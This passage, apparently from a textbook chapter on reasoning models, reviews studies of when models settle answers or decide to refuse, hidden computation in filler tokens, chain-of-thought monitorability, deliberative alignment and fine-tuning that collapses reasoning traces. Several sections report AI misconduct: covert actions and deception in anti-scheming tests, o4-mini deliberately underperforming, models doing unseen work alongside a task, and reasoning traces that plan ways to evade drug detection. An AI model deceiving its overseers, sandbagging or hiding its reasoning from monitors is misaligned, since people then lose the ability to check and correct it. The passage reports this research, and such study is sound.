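Chance is higher for the next mention because the correct candidate is never one of the options. To compare the probes, Han and colleagues subtract chance from each probe's accuracy and take the difference. For Qwen3.5-4B, the difference is (96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6), or about 70 percentage points.

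The probe could reliably identify the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was right 18.2% of the time. This rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A researcher who tested only the last position before the answer could easily have reported that the model had already reached it.

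To test whether the probe was too weak to find the final answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7%, so it could detect a fairly weak signal of that kind. The model might still have stored the answer in another form, which this test would miss.

Han and colleagues also found a case where this result does not hold. They gave Qwen3-8B 467 MMLU questions with thinking on and, much as Boppana and colleagues had, applied an attention probe to the whole trace so far. At points where the next option named was not the final answer, the probe for the next option beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 63.

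The second probe gained 40 points even before the model had mentioned any option by letter, so it was not simply copying from the trace. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was not solving the questions itself either.

The model, task, probe and positions all differ between the two experiments, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried a matched comparison, but some of the probes failed to train. For now, early answers on easy multiple-choice questions seem real, but the puzzle results are a reason not to assume that probes detect the same thing on other tasks.

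### When is an answer a decision?

Even when a probe predicts the final answer, it shows only that information about the answer is present in the model. In R1's Python trace, for example, the probe was 90% confident in one answer, but the model later gave another. R1 was leaning strongly toward the first answer at that point but had not decided on it.

Forcing a model to answer before it finishes reasoning shows what it would reply if it had to stop there, but doesn't show that the remaining text can't change the reply. To test that, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by adding a good argument for another option to the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Similarly, a probe may predict a refusal, or a model's choice to intervene in a situation, before the model has written it, but that doesn't show that the text still to come can't change the outcome.

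Han and colleagues tried to change the final answer by steering hidden states along the probe's direction. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, even when they steered at the position where the model writes its answer, which should have worked. They therefore treat the test as failed and conclude nothing from it. They also replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. This changed the next name as intended in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% for a state from a random position, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%. Controlling what a model writes next is evidently much easier than controlling its conclusion, at least with an edit at a single token.

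### Reasoning with meaningless text

If models can compute an answer without writing out the steps, they might benefit from extra tokens that contain no reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on 13 models. They told each model to answer a mathematics problem immediately, showed it ten solved examples, and placed the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. The numbers were the same for every problem, so they carried no information about it.

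| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The arithmetic problems had five to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems had two four-digit numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is less reliable because the researchers could not always stop the model from writing out its reasoning. They discarded the responses where it did, and the remaining problems may have been easier.

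The model may get some of the benefit of filler by working on the problem in the filler tokens' hidden states, but this doesn't explain every gain. One result for Opus 4.5 supports the explanation. When the filler was the word "pause" repeated, multiplication accuracy rose by 8.9 points if the filler came after the question but only 1.6 if it came before, where its hidden states can't draw on the question. But in Qwen3-235B, with no solved examples in the prompt, counting raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when the filler was blocked from attending to any earlier text, so that gain can't have come from working on the question during the filler.

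Hidden computation could also serve a purpose that the user doesn't know about. In another experiment, the system prompt told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other problems did not fall. A product is odd only when both factors are odd, so the model could have followed this rule by checking two digits. On rules about division by 3 and 7, which are harder to check, filler made no significant difference. The experiment shows that models can do a little unseen work alongside a task, but not that they can carry out a complicated hidden plan.

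Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach this ability to Qwen3-235B by fine-tuning it on filler sequences that Opus 4.5 had produced. Some runs applied the loss to every token, and others only to the answer. The model learned to reproduce the filler, and its arithmetic improved, but it did just as well without the filler. Training it to imitate the text had not transferred whatever Opus 4.5 computes while producing that text.

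Training could have built up useful computation at the filler positions even though the loss covered only the answer, but it didn't in this case. The researchers mention earlier work in which models did learn to benefit from filler, on problems that split into parallel parts, after training designed for it. The failure therefore shows only that the transfer isn't automatic. Similarly, reinforcement learning (RL) made Qwen3-235B better at multiplication, but afterwards filler raised accuracy only from 73.19% to 73.62%, which could easily be chance.

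### Newer models need less text

Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have surpassed. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how different parts of development affect what a reader can learn from a chain of thought. They measured how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how far models can control what their chains of thought contain. A model that reasons well without a chain of thought can leave steps out when it writes one, and a model with enough control over the contents could write them to suit the reader.

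Reasoning without a trace improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $L$ is the total loss over $T$ tokens, as defined earlier, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining is designed to lower this number. One plausible reason for the link is that writers skip steps, so a model that predicts their next words well has to work out some of those steps internally. RL and training on text from other models could also increase control over the trace.

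Pachocki and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning traces, but they call both measures imperfect proxies. The main gap is between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything may still write out its real working when it has the chance.

Other recent work supports the same conclusion. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base models' perplexity correlates strongly with what their fine-tuned versions can do without a chain of thought. It also mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token. Korbak and colleagues argue that long chains of steps must go through the text because only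 a limited number of steps fit into one pass through the network. Looping raises that limit without adding any text to the trace. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) tested frontier models before release and report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

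### How much of the reasoning is in the text?

How much the written reasoning shows depends on how much of the task a particular model can do in its hidden states, so no single percentage would be meaningful. When a large model can answer a question from memory, the text contains little of what determines the answer, and much of it comes after the answer is already available. On graduate-level science questions, R1's trace seems to help it reach the answer, although about half of the trace could be removed with little loss of accuracy. Planning problems are less clear, because the timing scores there are poor but are only weak evidence of whether the model needed the text.

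The range of arithmetic problems that models can solve without written reasoning can grow quickly. On problems with five to seven operations, with no written reasoning or filler, GPT-5.2 was right 23.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 99.8% of the time. Baherwani and colleagues could not fully rule out selection effects for either model, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. GPT-5.2 could therefore need a written trace to solve a problem that GPT-5.5 can solve without one.

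Because of this dependence on the task, some changes in the poison-gas model's trace are more informative than others. Recognising that a request is dangerous is probably closer to recall than to a long calculation, and probes can often detect the harm by the request's last token, before the trace begins. A new sentence about the danger is therefore weak evidence that training changed how the model recognises it. Planning a synthesis, however, takes many steps that build on earlier ones. Suppose the model used to get those steps right in its trace and now makes mistakes that carry into its answer. Training has then more likely affected its reasoning, provided the model isn't making the mistakes on purpose.

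## Where does a reasoning model decide to refuse?

A chat model that writes no reasoning has to decide whether to refuse before its first word, because that word begins either an apology or an answer. A reasoning model can decide while it processes the request, while it writes its trace, or when it moves from the trace to the answer. Suppose the poison-gas model is a reasoning model. If it decides to refuse before the trace begins, the sentence about danger in its trace doesn't affect the outcome. If it decides during the trace, training that changes the written reasoning can also change whether it refuses.

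### Same request, different traces

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point at which four open models decide to refuse. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, learned to reason by imitating about 800,000 samples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and their developer documents no safety training for either. Qwen3-8B also learned from a larger model. OpenAI trained the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety rules.

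The researchers collected 1,946 harmful or borderline requests from five public test sets. For the first experiment they added 500 more borderline requests, because gpt-oss refused so many in the original set. Each model wrote five separate traces per request, then five separate answers after each trace. A language model that did not see the traces scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and specific compliance).

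The experiment compares how much the scores vary across all 25 answers with how much they vary among the five answers that follow the same trace. Suppose a model always refuses after three of its traces and always complies after the other two. The 25 scores are fifteen 0s and ten 1s, so their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.49$. After any one trace the standard deviation is 0, so the choice of trace determined the outcome. Now suppose the model complies in two of the five answers after every trace. The standard deviation is 0.49 both overall and after each trace, so the choice of trace made no difference.

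| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, after one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Two runs on the same request differ only in the tokens sampled, so if the model refuses in one run and not the other, the request alone did not determine whether it would refuse. This variation fell in all four models once the reasoning trace was in place, and it almost vanished in gpt-oss.

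The averages exaggerate the effect somewhat. If a single answer out of 25 complies by chance, the standard deviation is 0.20 overall but averages only 0.08 within traces. Some of the drop in the distilled models would therefore appear even if their traces had no influence. Chance can't explain the clearest cases, though. Each model had at least 32 requests where the answers varied widely overall but hardly at all among answers that followed the same trace. If ten of 25 answers complied at random, all ten would follow the same two traces about once in 327,000 tries.

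The experiment provides little evidence about where a model decides to refuse a request that it refuses all 25 times. The model may have decided before the trace, or it may have reasoned its way to the same conclusion five times.

### One sentence or many

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in the trace where the outcome takes shape, using 32 of the clear cases for the distilled Llama model and 32 for gpt-oss. They cut each trace after every sentence, let the model finish ten times from each cut, and measured how much the answers varied. The variation dropped sharply near the start in the distilled model, often after the first sentence, but shrank gradually over the trace in gpt-oss.

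An average across traces can fall gradually even if each trace shifts abruptly, as long as the shifts come at different points. The individual gpt-oss traces shown do shift gradually, but they come from only three requests. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that labels harmful steps within traces, reports a similar contrast between models under attack. Some override their safety constraints gradually, while others switch suddenly to harmful planning.

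The researchers also wrote the opening sentence for the distilled Llama model and let it continue 15 times. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 in that model, and 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model. Both models imitate R1, so they may have inherited a link between certain openings and refusal, but nobody ran the test on R1.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may learn the form of deliberation without its full function. That would explain why the later sentences of its trace have so little effect on the outcome. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, warns that distillation may degrade safety and ranks both gpt-oss models among the three safest. But gpt-oss-20b is also the larger of the two models here and the only one with documented safety training, so the contrast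 can't be attributed to distillation.

Erasing a refusal direction from the hidden states made all four models comply more often, but this worked less reliably than it does in chat models. It also typically lowered the four models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

### Between the trace and the answer

A model can also turn away from refusing at the very end of its trace. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the last layer's hidden states and applied it throughout the traces of several reasoning models. In models that often complied with harmful requests, including R1's distilled versions, the predicted probability of refusal rose to a plateau about as high as in safer related models, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the trace. Models that refused reliably showed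 little or no fall.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse and then suppress that intention. They traced the fall in the intention to refuse to a small set of attention heads, the units that carry information between positions. Disabling about 3% of them brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. Fine-tuning on only the 700 examples with the steepest falls cut that share from about 32% to between 3% and 5% on one test.

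These interventions show that the heads matter, but the probe may not be detecting "intention". Its examples of refusal came from a collection of harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so a probe that detected only harm would have scored just as well. The experiments on opening sentences add to the doubt. If the first sentence of a trace has already led the distilled Llama model to comply, a high score halfway through is unlikely to mean that the model has decided to refuse. This is an inference, because the two studies used different requests. A simpler reading is that the model represents the harm throughout, but this representation stops leading to refusal just before the model answers. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned chat models showed a similar pattern, with the harm signal weakening just before the reply.

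The opposite mismatch also occurs, with harmful material in the trace and a refusal in the answer. In an example from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B set out ways to evade drug detection and then declined to help. Of the dataset's 5,000 traces, 46% were labelled unsafe, as were 45% of the answers. Harmful traces with safe answers could therefore make up anywhere from 1% to 46% of the dataset, depending on how often unsafe traces led to unsafe answers. These percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary models, because two of the four models studied had been modified to remove refusal, and 43% of the requests were harmless.

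*Chain of Risk* (2026) calls this pattern a leak. It also describes an "escape", in which the trace looks fairly harmless, for instance because the user presented the request as fiction, but the answer contains usable instructions. A developer would have to read both traces and answers to catch both patterns.

If a model works out a poison-gas recipe in its reasoning trace before refusing to give it, the model still knows the chemistry and can reason with it. Refusal training has then changed the answer but left that part of the reasoning in place. A trace without the recipe would not show that the model had lost the knowledge or the ability to reason with it, since the model may know the recipe and not write it down.

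Safer traces tend to accompany safer answers. In *SafeRBench* (2025), recognising harmful intent in the trace had a correlation of about −0.95 with the risk level of the answer. But training both the trace and the answer to be safe would produce such a correlation even if neither affected the other.

### Recognising harm without acting on it

*R1-ACT* (In et al., 2025) tested whether R1's distilled versions could recognize harmful requests. Given 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and asked which were harmful, the models did about as well as ordinary chat models. Yet the distilled Llama model complied with 76% of the harmful requests in one test set and 90% in another. The paper concludes that such models have enough safety knowledge but fail to activate it while they reason.

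As a first check, they added an instruction to decide whether each request was harmful before responding. Average compliance fell from 82.7% to 51.0% in the distilled Llama model and from 80.2% to 54.6% in the distilled Qwen model. This supports their explanation, though the instruction also suggests that the user wants the model to refuse harmful requests.

They then added the judgement to the training examples, which covered 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Each example's trace restates the request and states in one sentence whether it is harmful. The trace then works towards an answer if the request is harmless, or ends with a fixed sentence saying that no further thought is necessary if it is harmful. The harmful examples contain no answer, so training on the written reasoning alone was enough to produce refusals.

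The table compares this method with simpler versions of it. In each cell, the first figure is for the distilled Qwen model and the second is for the distilled Llama model. The harmless requests are ones that look harmful, and the reasoning score is the average across mathematics and coding tests.

| Training | Complied with harmful requests | Answered harmless requests | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
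| None | 79.1% / 79.4% | 99.6% / 99.6% | 72.6 / 58.1 |
| Refusals without the new reasoning steps | 3.3% / 2.1% | 54.8% / 65.2% | 55.8 / 54.1 |
| With the reasoning steps, harmful requests only | 4.1% / 7.8% | 22.4% / 25.2% | 69.8 / 58.7 |
| Full method | 17.1% / 9.8% | 69.6% / 88.0% | 69.5 / 59.8 |

Training on refusals without the reasoning steps gave the lowest compliance, but it lowered the Qwen model's score by 17 points on reasoning tests unrelated to safety. The Llama model lost only 4 points. One of the four tests is a competition with only 30 problems, but even a score of zero there would account for only 11 of Qwen's 17 points. So refusal training can damage reasoning in general, at least in a small model. The scores don't show whether Qwen became worse at solving problems or learned to stop reasoning too soon.

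The number of examples mattered less than what the traces contained. An earlier method, SafeChain, fine-tuned the same models on 40,000 R1 traces selected for safe content, but the Llama model still complied with 72.1% of harmful requests. According to In and colleagues, those traces keep R1's usual pattern of going straight from understanding a problem to solving it, with no step for considering whether the request is harmful.

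The trained Qwen model's failures suggest that its answers do follow the written judgement. It labelled a harmless programming question harmful, apparently because of a violent-sounding verb, and refused. It labelled a request to make a toxic gas at home harmless, because the user had called it educational, and helped. A model's answer can therefore follow its judgement of harm even when that judgement rests on surface wording, much as the two-number model relied on the word "poison".

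### Teaching a model the policy

R1-ACT has the model judge harm for itself. Deliberative alignment, the method that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, teaches a model a written safety policy and trains it to reason about the rules before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the steps as the company first applied them to its o1 family of reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
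2. It puts the relevant part of the policy into the system message for each request, and the model writes a trace and an answer with the rules in view. A reward model that also has the policy filters the results.
3. It deletes the policy from the system messages and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text.
4. It continues with RL, in which the reward model again has access to the policy.

The deletion in the third step is what makes the model learn the rules. With $s$ for the policy, $x$ for the request, $c$ for the trace and $a$ for the answer, the examples come from one distribution and the loss uses another:

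$$(c, a) \sim p(c, a \mid s, x), \qquad L = -\log p(c, a \mid x)$$

The model wrote the examples with the policy in its context and is now trained to produce the same text without the policy. To do that, it has to recall the relevant rule from its weights. Earlier methods used a policy only to label or rank answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples.

In OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 was better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, without refusing harmless requests more often. In one published trace, o1 decoded a request the user had written in a simple cipher, compared it with the policy and refused. A chat model would have had to decode the request and compare it with the policy before writing its first word.

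These comparisons measure only the models' answers, and o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training. thezvi adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks were essentially designed against models that don't reason about a policy, so attackers had not yet adapted to models that do.

### Using a policy or reciting it

A trace can quote the right rule without the rule affecting the answer. One way to test this is to replace the rule in the trace with one that permits the request and see whether the model then complies. A stricter experiment would train two copies of a model on policies that differ in a single rule, then give both copies new kinds of requests that only one of the policies permits. If the copies use their policies, their answers should differ. gpt-oss's answers barely vary after a given trace, which shows that something in the trace matters,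 but it could be a general tone of reluctance rather than the policy.

The closest evidence comes from a joint project on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes teaching OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a policy against such actions in a narrow set of situations, then testing them in 26 different ones. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the models quoted and applied the policy in new settings. Deception fell less in conversations that resemble ordinary use, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

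Some of the remaining failures suggest that the models were only reciting the policy. In rare cases a model reasoned about the policy and broke it anyway, and in a few it misrepresented the policy or made up new principles. The models had also become more likely to mention that they might be in a test, which could explain part of the improvement. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from o3's traces and rarer when they inserted them, so the text of a trace influences what o3 does. Removing or inserting the quoted rules in the same way would directly test whether the model uses them.

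In the online discussion *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming*, one of the project's researchers adds that in an experiment with a model trained to commit sabotage, almost all the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and RL removed only the last few per cent. The team also cut a section from the paper because it had not fully validated the findings. That section reported that after further training on general capabilities, o4-mini deliberately underperformed in 14 of 600 samples on one test, up from none, and cited the policy in none of the 14. One would expect this if citing the policy helps the model follow it, but the extra training could also have weakened both the citing and the compliance independently.

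Small models can learn to reason about safety without reliably answering safely. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on policy-based traces from reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion. The trained models still gave harmful answers, often to requests that they answered safely in most other attempts. A trained model's hidden state was usually closer to that of its original model at the end of a harmful answer than at the end of a safe one. When the researchers sampled eight answers and kept the one least like the original model, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average across three tests. They conclude that the unsafe behaviour survives from before the training. The similarity scores are consistent with that, but safe answers might also score lower because the training text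 was full of them.

Elaborate reasoning about rules may not be necessary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a study in which training on simple reasoning made models about as safe as training on elaborate reasoning did. If a short trace works as well as a careful discussion of the policy, the discussion probably adds little on the requests tested.

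Requests whose harm is not obvious are a better test of whether a model reasons about safety. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of the distilled Qwen model, one of them trained on policy-based reasoning. Both always answered safely when the text stated the harmful goal outright. When they had to piece the goal together from scattered fragments, the policy-trained version gave unsafe answers 45% of the time, compared with 18% for the other. A model with the same weakness would refuse a direct question about poison gas, quote the right rule, and still help a user who had spread the request over several documents.

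## What happens to reasoning when fine-tuning trains only the answer?

Deliberative alignment and R1-ACT train a model on written reasoning as well as on answers. Many datasets that people use to adapt a model to their own work contain only requests and replies, without reasoning. A reasoning model fine-tuned on such data may stop writing reasoning traces, write them differently, or get worse at solving problems. Each of these changes can lower a test score by the same amount, so the score alone doesn't identify the cause.

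### When the trace disappears

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each reply in the training data gave an explanation and then an answer, but no reasoning trace. They tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, school mathematics and programming.

They count a trace as valid if it is complete, has some content, and software can separate it from the answer. An invalid trace is empty, missing or truncated. The valid-reasoning rate $v$ is the share of responses with a valid trace, whether or not the reasoning in it is any good. They also measure accuracy among those responses alone, $a_v$. With $a_n$ for accuracy among the rest, overall accuracy is

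$$a = v\,a_v + (1 - v)\,a_n$$

If $v$ falls and $a_v$ stays high, the model writes traces less often but still does well when it writes one. If $a_v$ falls, it does worse even with a trace.

The table compares standard training with training whose loss covers only the reply. In standard training, each model's usual format determines how the missing reasoning trace appears. Each cell gives the valid-reasoning rate, followed by overall accuracy.

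| Model and test | Before | Standard training | Loss on the reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 73.0% / 28.9% | 0.0% / 54.1% | 83.0% / 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 98.4% / 95.3% | 60.2% / 79.5% | 99.6% / 96.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.6% / 23.8% | 59.2% / 19.9% | 71.3% / 31.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B, mathematics | 99.6% / 96.5% | 44.9% / 41.4% | 52.5% / 49.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chemistry | 57.4% / 32.4% | 0.2% / 54.5% | 53.7% / 38.9% |
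| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mathematics | 93.8% / 85.9% | 58.6% / 69.9% | 99.0% / 77.5% |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 73.0% / 34.0% | 0.0% / 53.5% | 82.0% / 50.0% |
| Nemotron-7B, mathematics | 100.0% / 94.5% | 99.4% / 92.4% | 100.0% / 92.6% |

After standard training, three of the four models almost never wrote a valid trace for a chemistry question. Their chemistry scores still rose by about 20 points or more, so the training would have looked successful from the scores alone.

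Fine-tuning on answers alone can teach a model to skip its reasoning, and the loss explains much of this effect. In Qwen3-8B's usual format, a training example without reasoning has an opening trace marker followed immediately by a closing one. If the model gives that early closing marker a probability of 0.1%, the marker adds 6.9 to the loss, far more than a typical word of the reply, so training quickly makes it more likely. Masking the empty trace out of the loss removes the direct reward for leaving it empty, though the model still trains on replies that follow an empty trace.

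Small differences in the format of the training data can greatly affect whether a model keeps producing valid reasoning traces, and neither format that Twist and colleagues compared was better for every model. When they left out the trace markers, Qwen3-8B produced valid traces on 96.3% of mathematics questions, compared with 60.2% when the data included an empty trace. The distilled Llama model did better with the empty trace, producing valid traces on 70.9% of chemistry questions, compared with 0.2% without the markers.

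The collapse extended beyond chemistry and the smallest models. Qwen3-14B also lost its chemistry traces. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics instead, its traces disappeared on mathematics and chemistry questions but mostly survived on programming tasks. Lower learning rates generally preserved traces for longer but led to smaller gains in chemistry. The developers of Mellum 2 avoid the problem by excluding conversations without a trace when they fine-tune the model's reasoning version (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026).

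### Less reasoning or worse reasoning?

Qwen3-8B's mathematics score fell by 16 points under standard training, but its accuracy when it produced a valid trace rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.4%. Twist and colleagues also had a language model check 100 valid traces from before training and 100 from after. It judged 94% of the earlier traces and 92% of the later ones correct.

These figures cover only the questions where the model still wrote a trace. If it had stopped writing traces on the hardest questions, a decline in its reasoning could go unnoticed. Only a small decline could be missed this way, because the model answered 95% of all the questions correctly before training.

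By the formula above, responses with a valid trace contributed 0.602 × 98.4, or 59.2, of the 79.5 points. The remaining responses had either an empty trace (21.7% of all responses) or a truncated one (18.2%). A truncated trace leaves no usable answer, so the other 20.3 points must have come from the responses with an empty trace, which makes them about 93% correct. Qwen3-8B therefore lost most of the 16 points by starting traces it did not finish. Skipping the trace lowered its score only slightly, perhaps because the chemistry data had taught it to put an explanation in the reply. Some of the reasoning would then have moved from the trace to the reply, but the researchers did not test this.

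Olmo-3-7B is an even clearer case of unfinished reasoning. It produced valid traces on 44.9% of mathematics questions and answered 92.2% of those correctly, which accounts for its whole score of 41.4%. In the run that Twist and colleagues examined, nearly all of its truncated mathematics traces ended because the model produced the end marker in the middle of its reasoning. Training on traces written by a stronger model worked well for the other three models but made this problem worse for Olmo, which then produced valid traces on only 22% of mathematics questions.

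The distilled Llama model was damaged in a different way. With the loss on the reply only, it wrote a valid trace for 99% of mathematics questions, but its accuracy when it wrote one fell from 89.2% to 78.1%. With a mask that covered only the empty trace, it wrote a valid trace for 100% of questions, and its accuracy was 71.7%. A loss mask can therefore keep a model writing traces without preserving its accuracy. These measures don't show whether the reasoning contained more errors or the answers followed it less closely.

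Masked training could also improve answers that followed a trace. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry questions with a valid trace rose from 39.6% to 54.1%, even though every trace in its training data was empty. On the third of the four tests, this is some evidence for deeper change, because what the model learned carried over to answering after a non-empty trace, which the training never included.

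### Training on a single decision

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tests more directly whether such learning carries over. Its model follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak up, for instance to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. Qwen3-8B can give this decision as a single token, either immediately or after a reasoning trace, so the researchers could train it in one mode and test it in both.

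Most moments call for silence, so plain accuracy would flatter a model that never speaks. Mendi and Bent use macro-F1 instead, which averages one score for speaking and one for silence. For each action,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the times the model correctly chose the action, $FP$ the times it chose it wrongly, and $FN$ the times it should have chosen it and didn't. The reported error rates correspond to 38 moments for speaking and 362 for silence. Before training, the model with reasoning spoke at 16 of the 38 and at 84 of the 362. That gives 0.23 for speaking and 0.84 for silence, and a macro-F1 of 0.536. A model that never spoke would score 0.475.

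| | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| After training on the decision token | 0.620 | 0.367 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B needed to write a reasoning trace, because without one it spoke at almost every moment. After training on the decision token alone, it did best without a trace, and writing one made its decisions much worse. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training degraded its reasoning. They tried to restore it with prompts and by writing the start of the trace for the model, but the model's performance fell further.

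The error rates suggest a more limited conclusion, because most of the fall in macro-F1 came from the model speaking more readily. With a trace, the trained model spoke at 76% of the moments when it should have and 62% of the moments when it shouldn't have, compared with 42% and 23% before training. The gap between those rates, a rough measure of how well the model tells the moments apart, shrank only from 19 to 14 percentage points, which is equivalent to about two of the 38 moments for speaking. Without a trace, the same model spoke at 92% of the right moments and 28% of the wrong ones, a gap of 64 points. So training had taught it to distinguish the moments well, but it could use hardly any of that skill when it reasoned first.

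A larger model, Qwen3-30B, did not show the same loss. Its score with a trace rose from 0.494 before this training to 0.562 after it, though the rise may be noise because the test had only 200 items. After training, the model scored higher without a trace, at 0.713.

### Keeping the trace in the training text

Mendi and Bent then kept the model's own reasoning traces in the training text but computed the loss only on the decision. The trained model still wrote a trace in about 99% of cases, but its decisions did not improve. Macro-F1 was 0.455 when 13% of the training examples called for speaking, the same share as in the full dataset, and 0.357 when half of them did.

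They attribute the decline to a change in how readily the model speaks. Their evidence is the AUROC, which is the probability that the model scores a random moment for speaking above a random moment for silence. Chance is 0.5. The AUROC was 0.637 before training and 0.66 after training on the half-and-half mixture, so the model ranked the moments about as well as before. They did not measure it for the 13% mixture, and a mismatch in proportions can't easily explain that mixture's lower score.

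The choice of training examples limits what this experiment can show. Mendi and Bent used only traces that the model had written before fine-tuning and that had led it to the right decision. After such a trace, the model already gives the correct token a probability close to 1. At 0.99, the gradient on that token's logit is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so training on the example barely changes the model. The cases the model gets wrong, including more than half of the moments when it should speak, never appear in training.

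The researchers left those cases out to avoid two problems. Asking the model to explain the correct decision after revealing it would have produced justifications written after the fact. Attaching the correct decision to a trace that argued for the wrong one would have trained the model to ignore its reasoning. The result therefore shows that a model gains little from imitating its own successes. EKLAV also computed the loss only on the answer, but it used traces from a stronger model and did improve passage ranking.

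### Reinforcement learning on the same decision

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need ready-made traces, so Mendi and Bent also trained the reasoning mode with GRPO. A reward for correct decisions gave a macro-F1 of 0.520, compared with 0.536 before training. A second version added a bonus,

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

where $d$ is 1 if cutting the trace short would have changed the decision, and 0 otherwise. This version scored 0.500, and a variant that compared the full trace with an empty one scored 0.549. Mendi and Bent found none of these scores meaningfully different from the one before training.

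In roughly 15 of every 16 groups, all eight samples earned the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from those groups. The researchers present this as a cause of the failure, but their follow-up suggests it isn't the main one. When they sampled more varied responses, doubled the group size and trained for longer, the share of uninformative groups fell to about 3 in 16, but performance levelled off in the same range. The test during that run had only 60 items and would have missed a small gain.

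The bonus was meant to make the model rely more on its reasoning, but it didn't. Any disruption to the trace pushes this model towards speaking, as does having no trace, and this is part of the problem. Cutting the original model's traces in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 points is an estimate of how much the content of the first half matters. After training with the bonus, the difference was between 6.3 and 11.0 points in three runs. The model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a trace, whatever the trace contained.

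A different reward that penalised missed opportunities to speak did change the model's behaviour. The model missed 16% of the moments when it should have spoken, down from 58%, but it spoke at 79% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. It wrote a reasoning trace every time. Training can thus change what a reasoning model does without removing its traces or improving its judgement.

### At the prompt or during the trace

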